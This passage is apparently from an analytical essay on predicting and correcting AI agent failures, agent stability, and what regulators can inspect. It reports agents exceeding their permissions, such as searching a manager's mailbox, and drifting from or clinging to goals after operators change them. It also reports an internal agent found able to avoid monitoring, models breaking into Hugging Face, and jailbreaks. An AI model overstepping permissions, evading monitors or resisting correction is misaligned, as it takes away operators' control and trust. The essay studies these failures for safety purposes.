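Wider evidence also suggests that models settle on wrong answers early. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that, in 14 combinations of model and test, uncertainty in the first part of the reasoning predicted failure better than uncertainty over the whole text. More reasoning may not help afterwards. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes 210 runs of one everyday problem in which the right answer was to drive. The model chose to walk in 194 of them, and still did so in at least 85% of runs when it had room for about 4,000 tokens of thinking.

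*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes a signal that predicts what a model will answer but doesn't show whether the answer is correct. In eight runs that ended in error, the signal settled on the eventual answer about 19 tokens in advance.

### When interrupting an agent makes it worse

Even an accurate prediction of failure may not help prevent it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. On new tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the text the agent was reading, much like Dumbrava's belief injection.

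The table shows how often three agents succeeded alone, followed by their best result with interruptions. HotPotQA has questions that require several documents, GAIA has varied tasks for an assistant, and ALFWorld has simulated household tasks.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
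| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Interruptions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. Simple accounting explains why. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they spoil. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

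which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly when left alone. Interruptions rescued 7 of its 42 failures and spoiled 11 of its 58 successes, so r was 0.167 and d was 0.190. The change was

0.42 × 0.167 − 0.58 × 0.190 = 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04

or four fewer correct answers. With the same r and d, interruptions would have helped only if the agent had failed on more than 53% of the questions.

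One question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic interrupted, so the agent started searching, which led to more interruptions. It ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Part of the trouble was that the critic intervened too often. It interrupted Qwen at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions, although the agent would have failed only 42 without it. But Qwen did worse with the critic than without it at every threshold Vasudev and colleagues tried on these questions. They also calculated that a perfect critic, which interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, would raise HotPotQA scores by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running every question twice and always keeping the better result would add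 7 to 11 points without interrupting the agent mid-run.

The critic reads text, so this experiment doesn't test probes. But the same accounting applies to any alarm, and r and d depend on how the agent reacts to the interruption as well as on the alarm's accuracy. Undoing one action and adding a generic warning are crude interventions, and more specific corrections might spoil fewer runs.

The formula also gives every failure equal weight, which a regulator wouldn't do. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices and gets 2% wrong. A correction system fixes half of the 200 errors but spoils 3% of the 9,800 good payments, so it fixes 100 payments and spoils 294. The system is still worth having if the average error costs more than about three times as much as a spoiled payment. That could well be true if errors send money to thieves and a spoiled payment just arrives late. The operator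 could reduce the damage further by holding suspicious payments for a person to check instead of telling the agent to try again.

### Steering the activations

Inside access allows a more direct intervention, which is to steer the model by changing its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α is the strength of the push. Researchers often find v by averaging the activations over runs where the model behaved as they wanted, then subtracting the average over runs where it didn't.

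Steering can change a probe's reading without changing what the model does. In the earlier example, a probe assigned the activations (2, −1) a 0.82 probability of deception. Subtracting (0.9, 0.3) from them lowers that probability to 0.5 because the probe calculates it directly from the activations. The model becomes less deceptive only if its later layers use that direction as the researchers assume.

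In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fault seen inside a model can be corrected, using 400 short medical cases, of which 144 were dangerous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the dangerous cases. A probe on its activations separated dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, so the activations held nearly all the information needed to tell them apart. The researchers then tried to make the model use this information in its answers. They also tested Steerling-8B, a language model whose designers routed its calculations through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that people can adjust.

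| Intervention | Missed cases corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: steering at standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, same strength | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering ten times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: adjusting sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling: changing relevant concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: changing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

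Strong steering gave a real improvement but left three quarters of the errors in place. The sparse autoencoder had found 3,695 features associated with danger, yet adjusting the top 20 changed nothing. Steerling's designers had built it to be readable, so its result bears on premise 3. Almost all of its concept activations were close to zero, so the labelled concepts apparently contributed little to its answers. Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing others at random.

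These figures probably exaggerate how much Qwen missed. Software checked each answer for certain keywords, and an improved version of it raised the measured share of dangerous cases that Qwen flagged from 45% to 73%. The table also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, where a strong push towards "danger" might cause false alarms. In AuditBench, a similar push towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have.

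Roy and colleagues had less success with factual errors. They steered seven models along the direction their probes found, at six strengths each, and did not correct a single wrong answer. They could not tell whether the direction was merely correlated with error or whether the intervention was badly designed, since it changed only one layer at one position. A simpler explanation may also be that steering a model towards truthfulness cannot supply a fact it never learned, such as who won a prize.

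In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step sums and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98. But the same probes were no better than guessing at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong, scoring 0.47 to 0.53.

They then used the probe to trigger corrections. Having the model redo the earlier step cut the share of runs that set off the probe from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but the model did not give more correct answers. Similarly, the CAST doctors had suppressed the warning sign without preventing the deaths. Another method generated several possible next steps and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four runs and spoiled none, which is promising, but the sample is very small.

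### Locating, editing and simply asking

Researchers who edit facts in language models met the same problem earlier. In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared the layers where a causal test located a fact with the layers where changing the weights best replaced it, and found that the first were a poor guide to the second. A fact can affect many layers on its way to the output, so editing any one of several layers may change the answer.

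Steering also has to compete with simply telling the model what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Google models include a chosen concept in their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by further training, and steering with sparse autoencoders was not competitive. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that includes the concept but is incoherent or ignores the user's question scores zero.

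Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think this was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features using posts from online forums, steering worked almost as well as further training but still fell short of prompting. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That advantage would disappear if a model were ignoring its instructions or hiding something. An overseer would most want another way to control the model in that situation, which neither study tests.

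### What a model of the mechanism would have to add

A detector shows that a fault is present. To support correction, a mechanistic model must also meet Woodward's condition as applied to repair, by predicting how many failures an intervention will fix, how many successful runs it will break and what else it will change. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, adds the practical requirement that explanations come with a formal account of what people can change in a system, who may change it and under what constraints.

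For common faults, an operator can measure these effects without understanding the mechanism. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen-3-8B had a failure rate of 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. With those values of r and d, interruptions should help whenever the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and they did help in the full test. Such a pilot treats the agent as a black box, and the operator has to repeat it if the agent or its work changes.

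A pilot can't do this for rare faults. If an agent seriously deceives people in 10 of every million tasks, a pilot of 50 tasks will almost certainly include no such deception, and an operator would need about ten million tasks to observe a hundred cases. Staged deceptions might respond to correction differently from real ones. A model of the mechanism would be most valuable for these rare faults, since it could predict the effect of a correction that nobody has been able to try. Researchers could first test such a model on common faults by recording the values of r and d it predicts before running the pilot.

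## What stability means for an agent, and whether it can be designed in

According to premise 4, people could also use a model of an agent's mechanism to make the agent stable. Dumbrava expects that knowing the couplings will help designers do this. Control engineers define stability exactly, but an agent can meet all of their definitions while making frequent mistakes, pursuing a harmful goal or ignoring its operators.

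### Exact definitions

Any claim about stability needs a state, x, and an update rule that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. For a ball rolling in a bowl, the state is the ball's position and speed, and the update rule comes from the laws of motion.

- An equilibrium is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as the ball at rest at the bottom.
- An equilibrium is stable if a system that starts close to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it in the end.
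- A Lyapunov function is a single number calculated from the state. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else nearby, and smaller after every step. Anyone who finds one has proved that the system returns, without having to follow every possible path.
- A system has a bounded response if inputs that stay within a limit can push the state only so far. This matters for agents because they receive new input all the time and may never come to rest.

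When the rule is linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t), we can quickly test for stability using the eigenvalues of A. Each eigenvector of A is a pattern of activity that keeps its shape from step to step and only grows or shrinks, by a factor called its eigenvalue. (Complex eigenvalues describe patterns that also oscillate, and only their size matters for stability.) If every eigenvalue is below 1 in size, all disturbances die out and bounded input produces a bounded response. If any eigenvalue is above 1 in size, almost any disturbance grows. Engineers also use this test on non-linear systems by approximating them as linear near an equilibrium, but the result then holds only near that equilibrium.

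### The cybersecurity agent as a moving system

Dumbrava uses eigenvalues too, but those of the propagation matrix. They show which couplings grow from one level of abstraction to the next, not how the agent changes over time. To study change over time, we need an update rule for the sectors' activity. The simplest candidate, which is an assumption for this example and not part of Dumbrava's paper, is

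x(t+1) = Gᵀx(t) + input

Here x lists how far perception, planning and reflection are above their normal activity. Each sector's new activity is the sum of all three sectors' previous activity, each multiplied by its coupling to that sector. The eigenvalues at level 1 are the solutions of

λ³ − 1.1λ² − 0.01λ − 0.043 = 0

and the largest is 1.14. The table gives the largest eigenvalue for each of Dumbrava's invented matrices. It also shows what happens to the agent's total activity after an alert adds one unit to perception and no further input arrives.

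| Couplings | Largest eigenvalue | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Level 1 | 1.14 | 1.50 | 2.64 | 5.12 |
| Level 2 (predicted) | 1.20 | 1.33 | 3.03 | 7.42 |
| Level 1, all couplings × 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The more reflective levels are the unstable ones. At level 1, a single alert keeps producing more planning and reflection long after it has passed. In a real agent, something such as a time limit would eventually stop the growth, but until then the agent would keep reviewing its plans. This counts against the suggestion that designers choose deliberative profiles for safety-critical work.

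Instability comes from the loops that the couplings form, so reading the table of couplings by eye would not reveal it. The largest coupling at level 0 is 0.9, higher than any at level 1, yet level 0 is stable.

Even at level 0, total activity rises by a fifth before it falls, because the eigenvalue test concerns only what happens in the end. A temporary surge could still do harm. A Lyapunov function for this level has to weight the sectors differently:

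V = 2.34 × perception + 1 × planning + 0.90 × reflection

V, calculated from the size of each deviation regardless of sign, falls by at least 37% at every step, including the first, when it drops from 2.34 to 1.46.

Multiplying all the level 1 couplings by 0.8 makes that level stable, but only narrowly, because its largest eigenvalue is 0.91 and the limit for stability is 1. If a new alert arrives at every step, total activity settles at about 4.2 at level 0 and about 15.3 at the damped level 1. Both responses are bounded, but an engineer might find the second too large.

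The result also depends on the assumed update rule. Suppose half of each sector's activity carries over to the next step by itself, so that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + Gᵀx(t). Every eigenvalue then rises by 0.5, and level 0 also becomes unstable, at 1.12. A table of influences therefore can't guarantee stability unless the update rule and the damping (how quickly activity fades) are also known.

### Reliability, constancy and safety

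An agent is reliable if it usually does its task correctly. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks with a controlled number of dependent steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, and one error ruins the task, a task of H steps succeeds with probability rᴴ. At r = 0.99, an agent would complete about 37% of hundred-step tasks.

Success fell in roughly this way in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On a task that required following a hidden chain by calling a tool, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at 4 steps but only 13% of the time at 16. Most of the models were small or old, so these figures do not describe current agents. The more lasting lesson is that agents rarely recovered once they had made an error. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third.

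Stability depends on whether an agent recovers from its errors. An agent that goes wrong in 1% of steps and never recovers has a 37% chance of still being on track after a hundred steps. An agent that goes wrong in 5% of steps, but recovers from an error with probability 0.9 at each later step, has about a 95% chance of being on track, since 0.9 / (0.05 + 0.9) = 0.947. The second agent does better despite erring more often because it recovers, provided that its temporary errors do no lasting damage.

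Stability is different from having constant goals. The cybersecurity agent at level 1 might keep the goal of defending its network while its planning becomes unstable. A stable agent might also change its goal whenever its instructions change, as long as it does so smoothly and settles quickly.

Consistent behaviour is not necessarily safe. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete within their permissions but where an unauthorised shortcut looked useful. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. Across 25,207 runs, the more capable models overstepped their permissions 43% to 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its tasks but overstepped in 57% of runs, and it completed the task without overstepping in only 40%.

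These rates barely changed across repeated runs, with a standard deviation below two percentage points for every model. Most of the overstepping came early, when agents collected more data than they needed, so it was a steady habit rather than the change in behavior that the word "drift" suggests.

The benchmark is a stress test, so it doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. But for 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models succeeded without overstepping, so the tasks rarely forced an agent to break the rules.

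### A controller with a certificate

Engineers can build stability into a component when they choose its update rule themselves. *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) adds such a component to small transformers with four to six million weights. These networks work through a problem in repeated passes, and the component helps determine when they stop. It also adjusts how strongly the main block acts and what the network's memory keeps.

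The researchers call the component an internal field. It holds a few numbers for each of six parts of the network, and these numbers behave like weights connected by springs. Signals from the network push them away from their resting values, the springs pull them back, and friction slows them down. In the version without extra rotational forces, the field's energy is

E = ½‖u̇‖² + ½uᵀKu

where u is the distance from rest, u̇ is its rate of change and K is the stiffness of the springs. When no signals arrive, friction (C) changes the energy at the rate

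dE/dt = −u̇ᵀCu̇

which is never positive. The energy therefore serves as a Lyapunov function, although the proof needs an extra step for moments when the field is briefly motionless. The energy acts like that of the ball in the bowl.

A computer has to run this motion in separate steps, which can turn a stable system into an unstable one. The researchers therefore calculated the eigenvalues of the one-step update in trained networks. The largest eigenvalue was 0.73 across the range of settings that training produced. They also found a single Lyapunov function that works for every setting in that range.

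The networks had to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. They trained on up to 12 rearrangements and were then tested on up to 24. The field did not improve accuracy, and every version got only about 6% to 8% of the longer problems right. A network can therefore contain a certified component and still give wrong answers nearly every time.

The field sometimes helped the network spend more passes on longer problems. The researchers measured this by the correlation between problem length and number of passes, averaged over 20 training runs. They also tried replacing the field with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), an ordinary learned component with a memory.

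| Type of rearrangement | Field | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps of neighbouring objects | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| Five-object cycles and swaps | 0.242 | 0.277 |

The GRU did about as well on the first type of problem and slightly better on the second, so Arrabal-Campos and colleagues claim "certifiability, not superiority". The GRU in their experiment had no certificate, though they cite published conditions that can prove stability for GRUs.

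The certificate covers the field's own motion but not the loop in which the field affects the network and the network's signals affect the field. The researchers tried to extend their proof to one part of this loop, the field's learned reaction to its own state. The proof requires the strength of that reaction to stay below 0.019, but in the trained networks it was between 0.37 and 0.92. Nobody has proved the loop stable, but this result doesn't show that it is unstable, and the networks did not diverge in training. Extending the proof to the whole loop would also require a limit on how sharply the transformer responds to the field, which the researchers don't have.

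Another finding weakens the idea that the stability was designed in. Of the 64 extreme combinations of settings that the design permits, 40 are unstable, and training happened to keep the networks away from them.

### Drift in trained models

Nobody has an update rule of this kind for a large language model, so researchers look for drift by measuring activations or behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can find these vectors the same way as steering directions, given only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then monitor the trait's strength during use, or suppress the trait if further training has accidentally increased it.

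Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to a model's whole character. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the activations with those recorded when the models responded in their normal helpful manner. The difference between the normal activations and the average over the roles is a direction called the assistant axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its usual self.

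The models stayed near their normal position in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about whether AI is conscious. Harmful answers were more common farther from that position, though distance was only part of the cause. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from normal, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

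This drift was mostly a response to input. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from one answer to the next. In one conversation, a jailbreak moved a model away from its normal position, and practical questions brought it back. However, a user's messages also depend on the model's answers, so the two can drift together. In another conversation, a simulated user became convinced that it had discovered a new kind of mind, and the model encouraged the belief more at each turn.

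To hold a model near its normal position, Lu and colleagues limit its activations with a rule they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activations h along the axis v, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 1 and the position is 0.2, the rule adds 0.8 in the direction of v. If the position is above 1, the rule does nothing, whereas ordinary steering adds to the activations regardless of their position. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers or 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

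This is one of the better results for changing a model from the inside, but the researchers used these same measures to choose the best of many settings. The jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three models, so after a 60% reduction roughly a quarter to a third of attempts would still succeed. None of the three was a frontier model or used written reasoning. Capping also only keeps a model in its normal character, and an agent that searches a manager's mailbox to write a better email may be acting in character.

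Some drift levels off by itself. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far three models' predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference, over short conversations. They fitted the change in divergence D from one turn to the next with a straight line:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

If b is negative (and above −2), the divergence tends towards an equilibrium at −a/b. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of its goal lowered its estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6. The fit is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back, because random errors in measuring the divergence also make b look negative. Even if the divergence is stable, it may settle at a bad level.

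Agents can do worse on longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely got out. The loop behaves like a second stable state, which can be as steady as normal operation.

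The survey also explains that an agent can lose a safety rule if the rule hasn't come up for a long time and software drops it while shortening the agent's history. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes a similar failure, called commitment drift, in which the agent's intention is missing from the text it reads at later steps. An engineer could put the missing sentence back, which is a more obvious remedy than looking for an altered goal in the activations.

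*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether an agent keeps to its goal can depend heavily on the history it starts from. Agents were told to maximise profit while managing a simulated portfolio, and received messages urging them to favour low emissions instead. The newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. They then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, and could see its history. Several that had resisted the pressure now continued the drift. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 stayed resilient in all the settings.

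These agents stayed near their goal when they started there but did not always return to it from further away. A test that applies only small disturbances to a well-behaved agent would miss this failure to return.

### Stable in the wrong place

Suppose a company tells its invoice agent to conserve cash, and the agent settles on delaying payments to suppliers too small to complain. The agent would pass any test of stability, because it always returns to this policy after confusing emails or new invoice formats disrupt it.

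Stability does not depend on whether an equilibrium is good or bad. If x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u, where the constant u represents the goal, the equilibrium is (I − A)⁻¹u. Changing u moves the equilibrium, but the eigenvalues of A, which do not depend on u, still determine whether deviations from it grow or shrink over time.

Stability can even make an agent more dangerous. Menon and colleagues point out that the risk from deception is limited because current agents cannot pursue goals steadily over long tasks. A steadier agent could carry out a harmful plan that takes weeks. But steady misbehaviour is also easier for a tester to find, if the agent does not recognise the test. An agent that misbehaves in half of all runs will probably do so within the first few.

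### Too stable to correct

Suppose the company notices the late payments and tells the agent to stop. If the agent treats the instruction as another disturbance, it will return to its old policy, and the faster it recovers from disturbances, the sooner it will undo the correction.

A thermostat avoids this conflict because its dial changes the temperature to which the room returns. A simple agent could work in the same way, with a policy x that moves halfway to a target r at every step:

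x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5r

If someone pushes x up by 1, only 0.03 of the push remains after five steps. If the operator raises the target r by 1, x rises by 0.97 over the same period. The eigenvalue is 0.5 whether or not operators can change r, so the agent is equally stable either way. Designers have to provide correctability separately, by deciding who can change the target and making sure that the agent follows it.

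Menon and colleagues tested something close to this. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted pressure to abandon the old goal when it was still correct, but they consistently kept it after the change. GPT-5.1 switched at once, so whoever controlled the instructions could correct it. It was also stable against the user in a separate test, where it followed its original instructions in every run when a user's message contradicted them.

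The two models that kept the old goal may have missed the change and continued the pattern in their history, rather than resisted correction. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal. The experiment does not show what an agent would do if it had a reason to prevent the change. A dial also gives control to anyone who gains access to it, so the agent needs a reliable way to tell its operators from an attacker.

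### Surroundings, learning and groups

Proofs of stability often assume that inputs stay within a bound, but attackers on the open internet can choose inputs that exceed it. Engineers can enforce some bounds from outside the agent, for example by stopping a review of a plan after ten rounds or limiting daily payments. These measures limit the damage but don't bring the agent back to good behaviour.

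An agent that learns, or whose couplings depend on its beliefs, changes its own update rule. A sequence of rules can be unstable even when each rule is stable by itself. Suppose planning passes twice its activity to reflection on odd steps, reflection passes twice its activity to planning on even steps, and nothing else carries over. Either rule alone would end all activity within two steps. If they alternate, one unit of planning becomes two of reflection, then four of planning, doubling at each step. Checking each setting's eigenvalues separately would not have ruled out such growth, so Arrabal-Campos and colleagues needed a shared Lyapunov function. When they included a second type of motion in the set, no shared function of the kind they sought existed.

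Groups of agents raise the same problem. Imagine two companies whose purchasing agents order the same scarce part. Each agent carries half of its excess order over to the next round and adds 0.8 times the other agent's excess, for fear of a shortage:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.8y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.8x(t)

Each agent alone has an eigenvalue of 0.5 and quickly returns to normal. When the two interact, the largest eigenvalue is 1.3, so one extra order grows to a total of almost 14 after ten rounds. A regulator who certified each agent separately would approve both. The pair would be stable if each agent reacted to the other with a strength below 0.5, but neither company can see or set how strongly the other's agent reacts.

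There is little evidence on how real groups of agents settle. *Agent Drift* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, leaves open whether such systems eventually reach a new equilibrium or keep getting worse. Certifying a group would require knowing how all its members respond to one another, and they may belong to different companies and change from week to week.

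## What regulators can inspect, and whom they must trust

If researchers produced a correct mechanistic model of an agent, the developer would probably have it first, along with the weights, the training data and the staff who could explain them. Premise 5 is that an outside regulator can obtain the mechanistic model and check that it is correct. Whether a regulator can do this depends on law, security and staffing as well as science.

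### What the law lets authorities see

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
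- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or through further technical means, "including source code".
- Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

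A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the source code that runs a language model may be fairly ordinary, and an inspector who wants to use a probe needs the model's weights or activations, which are separate from the code. "Further technical means" could cover both, but Article 92 names neither, so a provider could dispute a request for them.

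American states require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

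New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a first for a state law.

| Law | What it provides | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and information on request | Process, and the provider's own test results |
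| EU AI Act, Article 92 | An evaluation by the AI Office or its experts | Behaviour, and internals if the access goes deep enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Power to require changes | None, since it acts on evidence from elsewhere |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Process, and behaviour after an incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and faster incident reports | Process, and behaviour after an incident |
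| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Mainly process |

None of these laws requires a developer to have a mechanistic model or to examine activations. California's could slightly discourage both. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that looks harder for such deception is more likely to find something it has to report.

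Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has to enforce the Act using definitions that providers partly write themselves. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but it is also a judgement about which error is worse, and OpenAI does not identify it as one in the system card. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps where providers make such judgements and require them to explain each one. The threshold of a deception probe would belong on that list, because setting it means trading missed deceptions against false alarms.

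### What outsiders have found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had some of the deepest access so far. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

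A second review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report to work from and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring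 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This reassurance depends on what the models could not do, so it will weaken as they improve. A regulator would then need evidence about the models' aims or the safeguards, and the reviewers found the report's evidence on these points inadequate.

In November, METR published two more assessments, this time with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, but in the private report it gave a central estimate just under 2 and added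 that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Someone who had read only the public report could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

Researchers given access to monitoring systems have also found gaps. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several ways for an internal agent to avoid monitoring. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

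These results came from documents, logs, conversations with staff and tests of the monitors, and none depended on a mechanistic model of the agent. Most of those sources fall under what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. This kind of access also mattered most in the 2025 auditing game, where the one team without the training data failed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing comes too late if it covers only the finished model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during development, long before any test of a final version could have caught the problem. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the finished model.

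Anthropic and OpenAI have both since given outside evaluators internal access. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

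The terms limit what the public will learn. According to the announcements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

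The pilot also includes Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will analyse the models' internals. This comes closest to what premise 5 requires, but their assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's part looks like contract work, and that the programme as a whole falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

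All this access is voluntary. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release, only days before its chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. A law could make access compulsory, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

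### Obstacles to checking a model

Trade secrets are already a serious obstacle. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could speed up other developers. A public agency might have less trouble, because it can receive secrets under a duty of confidentiality and act on them without publishing them. The public would then have to trust the agency, as readers now have to trust METR.

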